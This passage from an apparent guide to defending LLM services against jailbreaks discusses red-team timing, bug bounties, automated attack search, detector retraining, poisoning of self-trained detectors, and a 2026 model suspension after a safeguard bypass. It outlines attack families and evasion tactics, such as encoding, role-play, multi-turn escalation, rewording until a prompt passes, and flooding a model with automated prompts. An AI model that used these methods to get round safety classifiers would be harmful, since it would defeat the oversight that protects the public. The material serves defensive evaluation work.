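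The time it takes to break a system can vary a lot between tests. If each further hour of work has the same chance of success, the chance that one of two equally strong systems takes at least r times as long as the other is 2 / (1 + r). A gap of at least 42-fold would occur about 5% of the time, so the difference between those two systems is probably real, especially since the first was broken with a known attack. A gap of at least tenfold would occur 18% of the time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that some providers' latest models took more like 30 minutes and others more like five hours. Those figures are rough, and a change from six hours to seven would be weak evidence that a system had become stronger.

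The more recent jailbreak development times come from cybersecurity tests, so they don't continue the biological series. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and no retest shows how much the changes helped.

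The institute and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repair on GPT-5.6, which was released in July 2026. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the attacks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. During testing, the institute's testers could read the exact policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. Outside attackers can't see any of these, so they would probably take longer.

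The best recent result is for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, the UK institute, private firms and internal teams spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. Anthropic wrote this while contesting an order that followed reports of a narrower jailbreak, and it expects someone to find a universal one eventually. If the total were 3,000 hours, the rule of three would put the upper limit at one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar testing.

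These figures do not rise steadily. The institute found large differences between providers and between kinds of misuse, which it attributes mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. Across models, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. A time measured for biological questions on one system is weak evidence about cyber requests on the same system, so each domain needs its own series of measurements.

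### Bug bounties and invited testers

A bug bounty pays members of the public for the faults they report, which brings in people with habits and ideas that the developer's own staff may lack. Anthropic reports that the bounty programme for its first classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. Further testing then revealed the two families of attack that led to the new design.

Bounties look cheap because participants who fail go unpaid. The 1,736 hours spent on the production system would be worth about $174,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour, while the maximum prize was $35,000. But people who expect to fail can stop, so a strong defence may attract less testing than a weak one. An operator that records only submissions cannot tell whether people tried hard and failed or soon lost interest.

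Invited testers are paid for their time and can work with inside information. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. Like the UK institute, they could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI first checked whether each reported attack worked on several examples, then ran the promising ones on long cybersecurity tasks, where a real attacker would need the jailbreak to keep working over many steps. This access helps testers find faults, but the resulting times can't be compared with those from a bounty.

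According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK government's institute and its US counterpart tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and their findings led Anthropic to change the architecture as well as individual filters. The US institute also attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It succeeded about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws with hijacking of the agent, a route that testers who could only send prompts would have missed.

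An operator that can afford both a bounty with fixed rules and invited testers with full access should use them for different purposes. The bounty produces results that the operator can compare over time, and the invited testers find faults sooner. Adding their successes together would spoil the comparison, because the total would rise whenever the operator hired better testers.

### Automated red-teaming

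In automated red-teaming, software generates the attacks, sends them and grades the replies. The simplest kind combines known techniques without adapting to the defence. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks that can form more than 100 million attacks. In July 2026, they tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by experts, and graded the attacks in five domains covering weapons and cyberattacks.

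| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The last two costs, from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), are statistical lower limits. Each covers all five domains together and counts a jailbreak only once even if it works in several, so the cost for a single domain can be lower. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $24 for Grok's cheapest domain.

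Random search was good at finding a model's weak areas but understated their severity. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Yet on Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The experts had concentrated on a few effective techniques.

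If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.3%. If those attacks were drawn evenly from 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 of the combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues also left out methods that change an attack in response to the target's replies, and they describe their standard as a minimum. That caution matters, because GPT-5.6 Sol passed their test in the same month that OpenAI reported the UK institute's universal jailbreaks. The two results are compatible, because the institute's testers adapted their attacks and had inside information, and OpenAI had already worked on the jailbreaks they reported. But $14,200 is a limit for someone who uses FAR.AI's method, and a skilled person using another method might spend much less.

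Adaptive search is stronger but can be far more expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $1.4 million at a hypothetical $2 an hour. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks under the best attack and 83.6% without the attack. Some jailbreaks that Anthropic studied made the protected model much less accurate, but this one barely lowered the model's score, so an operator cannot assume that a jailbreak will make the answers worse.

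Despite all that computing, the UK institute's specialists still found other universal jailbreaks. People can notice when a method is missing from the software's tests, which explore variations on methods its designers have thought of. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their own experience that periodic human red-teaming has to accompany synthetic tests, because developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can fit the defence to a limited set of cases.

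The strongest testers combine manual and automated attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the UK institute's team asked a model for instructions to make a lethal mixture and, when it refused, used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it complied. A log of that session would contain thousands of queries and one success, which is another reason to record people's hours alongside the queries.

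An automated attacker can change between rounds of testing. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to discover attacks by playing against defending models, and it can keep improving with more computing power. It is currently best at prompt injection. An operator with such a tool should use a frozen copy to compare rounds and the newest version to look for faults in the defence. If the frozen copy's success rate stays level while the newest version's rises, the attacker has improved and the defence has probably not changed.

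### When to run a new round

Regression tests are quick enough to run after every change. Rounds of human red-teaming take weeks, so each one needs a specific reason. The schedule below is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Event | Regression set | Automated search | Human round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software or configuration change | Yes | If it affects how exchanges reach the classifier | No |
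| New classifier or threshold | Yes | Yes | If the design has changed |
| New protected model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New form of access, such as tools or fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New kind of jailbreak reported elsewhere | Add the jailbreak to it | Yes, with variations on the jailbreak | If variations get through |
| No known change | Weekly | Continuously, at low volume | Twice a year |

Configuration changes are on the list because mistakes in the surrounding software can let attacks through even if the classifier is sound. Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs could act as effective jailbreaks and recommend testing the system end to end.

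A new protected model needs a human round of testing even if the classifiers stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack, for example if it can read a language or an encoding that a weaker monitor cannot. An update can also make a model harder to jailbreak in one domain and easier in another. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biological misuse fell from ten to none, but the number stayed the same or rose in each of the other four domains, so an operator that retested only the biological questions would have recorded an improvement.

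The last row covers attackers who improve while the service stays the same. The fixed detector that Piet and colleagues studied missed far more attacks after nine months, so an annual round could come too late. Even with two rounds a year, the automated search has to cover the months between them with the methods it already has.

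## Retraining the detector on a schedule

Developers can add attacks found through sampling and red-teaming to the detector's training data so that its next version catches them. In the most detailed study of regular retraining, Piet and colleagues tracked a detector over ten months of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining kept it accurate even when the detector labelled its own training data. Self-labelling would save people a lot of work, but it depends on conditions many live services don't meet.

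### The JailbreaksOverTime data

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat and have real dates. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from a larger collection gathered from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers relabelled that collection, largely by hand, and discarded most of it, including 1,036 role-play prompts that would not work with an arbitrary harmful question.

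The other 3,000 jailbreaks follow a simulated timeline. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived snapshots of the website that ranked jailbreaks by votes, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws imitated novices, who choose jailbreaks in proportion to their votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who prefer those gaining votes fastest. The researchers paired each jailbreak with its own harmful question so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the questions.

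Those 3,000 prompts use only 74 different exploits, or about 40 prompts per exploit. Popular exploits come back week after week, so the attacks change more gradually than they would if attackers kept abandoning old methods.

The detector is a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters that reads only the prompt. When it was trained on the first month's data and not retrained, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, at a 0.1% false refusal rate. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over time, it missed about 21 of 390 in the last month.

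### Self-training

In self-training, a detector labels new data and then learns from its own labels. The version in this study works as follows:

1. People label every prompt from the first month, and the researchers train the detector on those labels.
2. During the next week, the detector classifies each new prompt, and its verdict becomes the prompt's label.
3. At the end of the week, the researchers add these prompts to all the earlier ones and retrain the detector.
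4. The new version classifies the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats without any more human labels.

At a 0.1% false refusal rate, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. It missed about 10 jailbreaks after the first month, rather than about 150. Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better, also catching 99.7%.

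Self-training, where a detector retrains on its own labels, works if attacks change slowly enough for the current version to recognise most of the new ones. The detector can't learn the right answer from a label it got wrong. Suppose that attacks and harmless prompts form two tight clusters on opposite sides of a circle, and the detector's boundary runs through the centre between them. Each week, both clusters move 30 degrees round the circle. The old boundary still separates them, so the detector labels them correctly, and retraining on those labels turns the boundary to match.

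If the operator waits four weeks to retrain, the clusters will have moved 120 degrees and each will be on the wrong side of the boundary. The detector will label every attack harmless and every harmless prompt an attack, and retraining on those labels will reinforce the mistake. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) uses a similar rotating example to explain self-training for malware detectors.

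### When self-training fails

Piet and colleagues varied the amount of initial data, the retraining interval, the model and the share of data used. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks caught.

| Initial human labels | Retraining | False refusal rate | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly | 0.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
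| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| One month | Weekly | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month | Weekly, model a third of the size | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, only the final layer trained | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain half of the data | 1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | – |

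With only a week of human labels at the start, the self-trained detector could not reach a false refusal rate of 0.1%. At 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the detector that was never retrained. Longer intervals between retraining then removed the remaining benefit. With a month of initial labels, monthly and weekly retraining both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data. Each missed about one jailbreak, so the test could not have revealed a small difference.

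The two cheaper models caught nearly every attack when trained on human labels. This shows that they could learn the new attacks and that the problem was training them on labels they had produced themselves.

Retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts it is least certain about saves computation, but the retrained detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false refusal rate, compared with 98.0% without retraining. When the detector labels the prompts itself, it is most likely to mislabel the uncertain ones, so leaving out the confident labels makes errors a larger share of the training data. If people do the labelling instead, uncertain prompts are often the most useful ones to label.

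The researchers repeated only the main comparison, using ten random seeds. Even in that comparison, the result without retraining varied by about 2 percentage points, so the gap between 97.8% and 98.0% is not evidence of harm. The drop from the 99.8% achieved with all the data is more convincing.

### Active monitoring

Self-training can't correct for an attack that the detector doesn't recognise. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports tests in which the researchers left one kind of jailbreak out of training at a time. The more the omitted kind differed from the others, the less likely the detector was to catch it.

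For such cases, Piet and colleagues built active monitoring, which tests whether a suspected jailbreak also unlocks other harmful questions:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's reply, and the system continues only if the reply looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the exploit from the harmful question. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The system combines the exploit with ten other questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
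4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system marks the prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm avoids the common mistake of treating repeated answers as separate successes. Some long prompts make the model ignore the new question and answer the original one again. All ten replies are then harmful in the same way, so the count stays at one.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts, at a false positive rate of 1%. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the 4.1% miss rate as the detection rate.) Active monitoring also did much better than the self-trained detector on two types of automatically generated attack that were not in the dataset. The table covers only prompts that produced harmful replies.

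| Attack type | Prompts tested | Share with harmful replies | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |

These prompts came from only 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG exploits, each combined with 50 questions, so the percentages are less certain than if every prompt had used a different exploit. Most misses occurred because the language model in the second step could not separate a nonsensical exploit from the question.

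On most services, using active monitoring to block more exchanges would not be worth the extra false positives. When the researchers added it to the self-trained detector, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and false positives rose from 1% to 1.1%. On the invented service, that would stop one more attack every ten days but refuse another 10,000 harmless exchanges every day.

It also takes a lot of computing power. The moderation tool wrongly marked 1.14% of harmless replies in the researchers' tests, and at that rate the service would have to generate more than a million test replies a day. It makes more sense to run active monitoring on a sample, group the suspected jailbreaks by exploit and have an analyst read a few from each group. A confirmed new exploit can then go into the training data with a human label.

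### Rare attacks and attackers who adapt

An average week in JailbreaksOverTime contains about 90 jailbreaks and 450 harmless prompts, so at a 0.1% false refusal rate the detector wrongly flags less than one harmless prompt a week.

If the invented service used the same procedure, more than 99% of its attack labels would be wrong, because under 1% of the exchanges it blocks are attacks. Retraining on those labels would teach the classifier to repeat its false refusals.

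A stricter labelling rule helps only a little. If the service labelled an exchange as an attack only when the classifier scored it above 5, it would correctly label about 110 of the week's 700 attacks and mislabel 20 harmless exchanges. Most of the labels would be right, but they would cover only the attacks that the classifier already recognises best.

Malware researchers met this problem earlier. Alam and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that learned from its own labels. Its performance collapsed when later researchers corrected unrealistic features of its test data, including the ratio of harmless to malicious apps. Its errors had become training data and produced more errors, which is known as self-poisoning. To limit this, Alam and colleagues set separate confidence cut-offs for malware and harmless files, because malware changes faster than harmless files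 do. Their method did better than the alternatives on five malware datasets, but they did not test it on jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks in the data are easier to detect than current attacks for other reasons too. Besides assuming that nobody was trying to evade the detector, Piet and colleagues studied only single-message universal jailbreaks that people wrote in 2023. The study doesn't cover attackers who spread a request over several messages or keep rewording it until it passes.

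Rewording is especially damaging to self-training because the version of the prompt that finally passes enters the training data labelled harmless. Keeping only the labels the detector is confident about wouldn't prevent this. One of Leong's small classifiers missed some altered prompts, and the 18 of these that it processed in full scored about 0.01 out of 1, the same as ordinary harmless prompts.

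### Deliberate poisoning

If a service retrains its detector on its own traffic, anyone who can send it prompts can influence the next version. An attacker might try to get the detector to accept a type of attack as harmless, or to refuse harmless prompts on some subject until the operator loosens the threshold.

This may take little data. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack on systems that train on guessed labels. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled data, whereas comparable attacks on human-labelled data needed 1%. On the invented service, 0.1% of a week's traffic is 70,000 exchanges, which an attacker could send automatically from a few hundred accounts. Training on a small sample of the traffic doesn't change the share the attacker needs.

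Even with human labels, attackers may be able to poison the training data if software uses confirmed attacks to generate more examples. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) corrupted 1% of the training data in such a system and made the classifier refuse up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless prompt, or miss up to 96% of harmful prompts.

An operator can reduce the risk of poisoning by limiting how many training examples come from any one account, removing near-duplicates and having people check a sample of the generated examples. A patient attacker with many accounts could still get round the first two measures. The operator should also test each new version of the detector on fixed prompts that never came from live traffic. This test can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it will probably miss a fault that affects only one unusual subject or phrase.

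### Forgetting old attacks

A detector retrained only on new attacks can lose its ability to catch old ones. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because retraining changes weights that the detector also used to catch the old attacks, and the new data has no examples that would penalise the resulting errors.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three safeguard classifiers on 2,000 harmless examples of following instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and another classifier's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. The test used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for keywords. Granite Guardian's outputs were all unclear and none gave harmful help, so it may have lost the ability to state a verdict. The training also taught the classifiers to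 answer instructions rather than classify prompts, which makes it a harsher test than ordinary retraining. Even so, an operator who adapts a classifier to a new business using only harmless examples should check that it still catches attacks.

The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on a chat model succeeded 66% of the time after ordinary training on harmless mathematics problems, while two methods that reused old data kept the rate below 2%. A detector may not forget in the same way as a protected chat model, but evidence from a commercial detector supports the same conclusion.

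*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, retrains its detector. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the results are the company's own. When staff confirm a new threat, software generates about 4,000 labelled examples of it, half harmful and half harmless. It keeps 50–70% of them and adds these to the examples from earlier rounds. Each round retrains the original base model on all the examples, so a bad version is never the starting point for the next one.

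The table shows the detector's F1 scores over six rounds. F1 is out of 100 and falls when the detector misses attacks or flags harmless prompts.

| New threat, in order of retraining | Score at launch | Just before its own round | Just after | After the sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Territorial misinformation | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
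| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

The detector lost almost none of its ability to catch earlier threats, and its scores on six general safety tests stayed level or rose. But it remained weak against each threat until a round of retraining covered that threat. Five rounds of retraining on other threats raised its score for disguised mathematics only from 58 to 69, so frequent retraining is a poor substitute for finding new attacks.

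Ming and colleagues also tested which examples were worth keeping. They called an example hard if the current detector sometimes got it wrong or was unsure. In both rounds they examined, training on only the hard examples gave a score about 9 points lower than keeping some easy ones too. Software had checked these labels against a description of the threat, so wrong labels probably don't fully explain why training on uncertain data works badly.

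The company releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. This rule has two weaknesses. It compares each version only with the previous one, so a detector could lose 4 points in each of six rounds and pass every time. An operator should also compare each version with the best earlier score. The rule also doesn't directly limit false refusals. After the gambling round, the detector scored 98.6 but still flagged 1.5% of the harmless prompts in that test, which would be 150,000 a day on the invented service. Those prompts were probably harder than ordinary traffic, but a release test still needs its own limit on false refusals.

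Smaller updates can also avoid severe forgetting. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) changed only a small part of a detector for each new attack, and the detector's median F1 on the original kinds of prompt was still 85 at the end.

### Costs and timing

Training on all past data takes more compute as the data accumulate. If every week adds the same amount, weekly retraining for a year means processing 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 weeks' worth of data. Retraining every four weeks reduces this to 364, about a quarter as much. Piet and colleagues note that the growth in compute could become a problem over several years.

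For a small detector, though, the computation costs little. Sangfor's detector has 1.7 billion parameters and trains in about 6 hours on eight H100 chips, which would cost about $150 at a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour. A full round of retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

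An operator can make a first estimate of the retraining interval from how fast the detector's miss rate rises. In JailbreaksOverTime, the miss rate of the fixed detector rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. If the rise is steady and the operator can accept an increase of 1 point, it should retrain about every seven weeks. A service with adaptive attackers may need to retrain much more often, and should base its interval on the rise it measures in its own repeated red-team tests.

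The operator can also retrain the detector when attacks change. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when the mix of incoming attacks shifts, so that the operator knows to add the new type to the system or recalibrate it. Sangfor's system looks for groups of at least 30 similar conversations that are unlike anything in the training data, and staff decide whether they are harmful. Both methods can miss an attack that only a few people use.

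Some systems adapt continuously rather than on a schedule. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) reports that a detector that kept learning during use caught 40% of jailbreaks in one test, compared with 18.2% without that learning. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that builds up a knowledge base of attacks, and reports that it detected 93.1% of attacks from the prompt alone across more than ten attack families. Continuous updates leave less time to test each change before it reaches users.

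For a service where attacks are rare, retraining the detector monthly on human-confirmed attacks and harmless examples is a reasonable starting point. The attacks can come from red-team tests, labelled samples and public reports, and the harmless examples from a recent sample of traffic. The operator should also retrain when someone finds a new kind of attack, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one performs worse. Each new version needs a new threshold.

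## Responding to a newly found jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak that works today, the next scheduled retraining may be weeks away. Rapid response means blocking the whole class of attacks soon after seeing a few examples of it. The procedure has nine steps:

1. The operator receives a report from a bounty participant, a customer, a red-teamer or its own monitoring staff, and records the prompts, the replies and the model version.
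2. Staff reproduce the attack on the live configuration, with several harmful questions and several attempts at each.
3. They judge how severe it is. This determines how fast the other steps have to go and whether to take temporary measures, such as suspending the accounts involved.
4. They search stored traffic for earlier uses.
5. A language model generates variants of the attack, along with harmless prompts in the same style.
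6. Engineers retrain the classifier on the new prompts and the older training data.
7. They run the new version on harmless traffic and adjust the threshold if it refuses too much.
8. They release it to a small share of traffic first, and keep the previous version ready.
9. Red-teamers attack the new version with variants that differ from those in the training data.

Staff should reproduce the jailbreak as a clear failure so that they can later tell whether the repair worked. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of repairs that edit a model's activations, includes only cases in which the model gave practical harmful help, and leaves out vague or borderline replies. It also checks whether a repair damages the model's behaviour on similar prompts. A check on general traffic could easily miss this damage.

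The last step matters because a classifier will nearly always do well on the variants it was just trained on, and attackers will change their method once it stops working.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Rapid Response* because attackers kept breaking supposedly robust defences, sometimes within hours of release. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, gives a defence a few successful examples of an attack and measures how often new attacks of the same kind still succeed.

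The benchmark covers six families of attack: repeated rewriting by an attacking model, requests nested inside another task, instructions that change the model's rules, long prompts full of examples, gradual escalation over several turns, and encoded text. Each family also has an altered version that is left out of the defence's training data, such as one that uses a different code or a different kind of surrounding task.

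The researchers protected three chat models with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. They took one successful attack from each family and had a language model write 1,000 variants of it, in the same style but with different harmful questions. They then compared five defences.

| Defence | What it does with the examples and variants | Result after one example per family |
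|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier on them and an equal number of harmless prompts | Attack success fell more than 240-fold on the same attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones |
| Pattern matching | Blocks prompts that match text patterns written by a language model | More than 15-fold on the same attacks, but much less effective on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
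| Examples for the classifier | Shows the classifier the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Held up better on altered attacks than pattern matching, but did worse than fine-tuning |
| Added reminder | Appends a warning to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on the originals |

The factor of 240 is imprecise because it depends on a small number of successes. Testing 100 harmful questions for each of six families on three models gives about 1,800 attempts, so a 240-fold reduction leaves at most seven successes. A few more or fewer successes would change the factor considerably, though the reduction is clearly large.

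Most of the benefit came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier only on repeated copies of the single examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the original and altered versions. With 1,000 variants per family, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. This is probably because the classifier can learn a single example by its topic or exact wording, whereas the variants keep the technique constant and change the topic. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily across the models in between.

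### Why fine-tuning beat pattern matching

A text pattern describes a sequence of characters. In the benchmark, a language model wrote a pattern for each attack and had up to five tries to make it match that attack without matching any of a set of harmless prompts. The easiest way to do both is to pick wording unique to the attack. If an attacker then changes the spelling, the code or the surrounding task, the pattern no longer matches.

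A fine-tuned classifier instead scores its internal representation of the prompt. Because of its earlier training, requests that mean the same thing can have similar representations even when they are worded differently, so what it learns from one wording can carry over to another. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Representations alone don't guarantee the result, because the embedding classifier also used them. Its embeddings came from a small model and stayed fixed, while fine-tuning adjusts the representations.

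Wrong matches also add up as patterns accumulate. If 6,000 patterns each wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 10 million, the invented service would refuse about 6,000 harmless exchanges a day. A few patterns are still useful as a stopgap because they are quick to write and can block exact copies of an attack while the classifier trains.

The benchmark's results on harmless traffic are harder to apply to a live service. After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been, and refusals of WildChat prompts then rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which the original classifier had probably never seen, and they acknowledge that training on WildChat explains part of the good result. An operator therefore has to repeat the check on its own recent traffic.

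Faulty variants also cause false refusals. In one example in the paper's appendix, the language model was supposed to write a variant asking for a bomb but wrote one asking for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A classifier trained to treat such prompts as attacks would start to refuse harmless questions, which is another reason to have people check a sample of the variants before training.

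The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, and nobody tried to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may design attacks around it.

### Recognising new attacks automatically

Rapid Response starts after someone has spotted a successful attack. AdaptiveGuard, from September 2025, is designed to automate the detection as well. Yang and colleagues developed it with a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant. In their preliminary test, Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts when they were encoded in one particular way.

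AdaptiveGuard represents each prompt as a list of numbers f, taken from a late layer of a small language model, and measures how far it is from the average safe or unsafe training prompt:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average for one class, and Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where prompts rarely differ. If a prompt is farther from the nearer of the two averages than 99% of training prompts are, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and updates a small part of the classifier.

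The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds, and the system recognised about 96% of them as new. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, although one kind of attack took 38 updates. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, took a median of four.

These results come from an easier task than a live service would face. Yang and colleagues tested the updates only on attacks the system had already recognised as new, so the results don't cover attacks it missed. The updates also contained no false alarms, although the paper's precision figure implies that the system marked about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts (3.5%) as new. At that rate, the invented service would wrongly flag 350,000 exchanges a day, far too many to learn as attacks.

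The test also included no harmless prompts in the same disguises as the attacks. For example, one of the ten kinds of attack was translation into Zulu, so a classifier that blocked everything in Zulu would have scored perfectly on that kind of attack.

Sangfor's retraining system is designed to avoid this mistake. For a new style of attack, software turns at least 30 examples into rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests that already have labels. It rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the detector learns that the style alone is not a reason to refuse. In a test, the launch version flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, and the rate fell to 1.7% after the company retrained the detector on role-play attacks. Responding to a jailbreak can therefore reduce false refusals if the old classifier was reacting to style.

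Ming and colleagues also tried AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's threats. On two kinds of misinformation, it detected nothing unusual and never adapted. These examples covered new subjects in ordinary language and weren't jailbreaks, but an attack in ordinary language could go undetected in the same way. On the other four threats, it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as new. The comparison comes from a company with a competing product, though the researchers let AdaptiveGuard train on all the examples for those four threats, including those it hadn't marked.

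Sangfor still has people confirm each threat before a round begins, partly to make the system harder to poison. Generating the examples then takes about five hours and checking them takes about three, and training follows. Before the company automated these steps, staff could handle three or four new threats a month.

*GuardrailAgent* can prepare for an attack before it reaches the service. It searches for new jailbreak research every week or month, depending on the operator's settings, and adds a summary of each method to the material its detector uses. This can help only against methods that have been published.

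### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went out of service for almost three weeks because of a single reported bypass. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

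Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

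Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the government said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, giving the model the capabilities of Mythos. The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the White House feared attackers could use the bypass for disruptive cyberattacks, potentially on a large scale.

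Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a much smaller jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, and that treating it as one would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

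Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

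That comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do. It doesn't show what the technique could have got the model to do on harder targets, which is closer to what the government feared. Anthropic also describes the behaviour as routine defensive work, although exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

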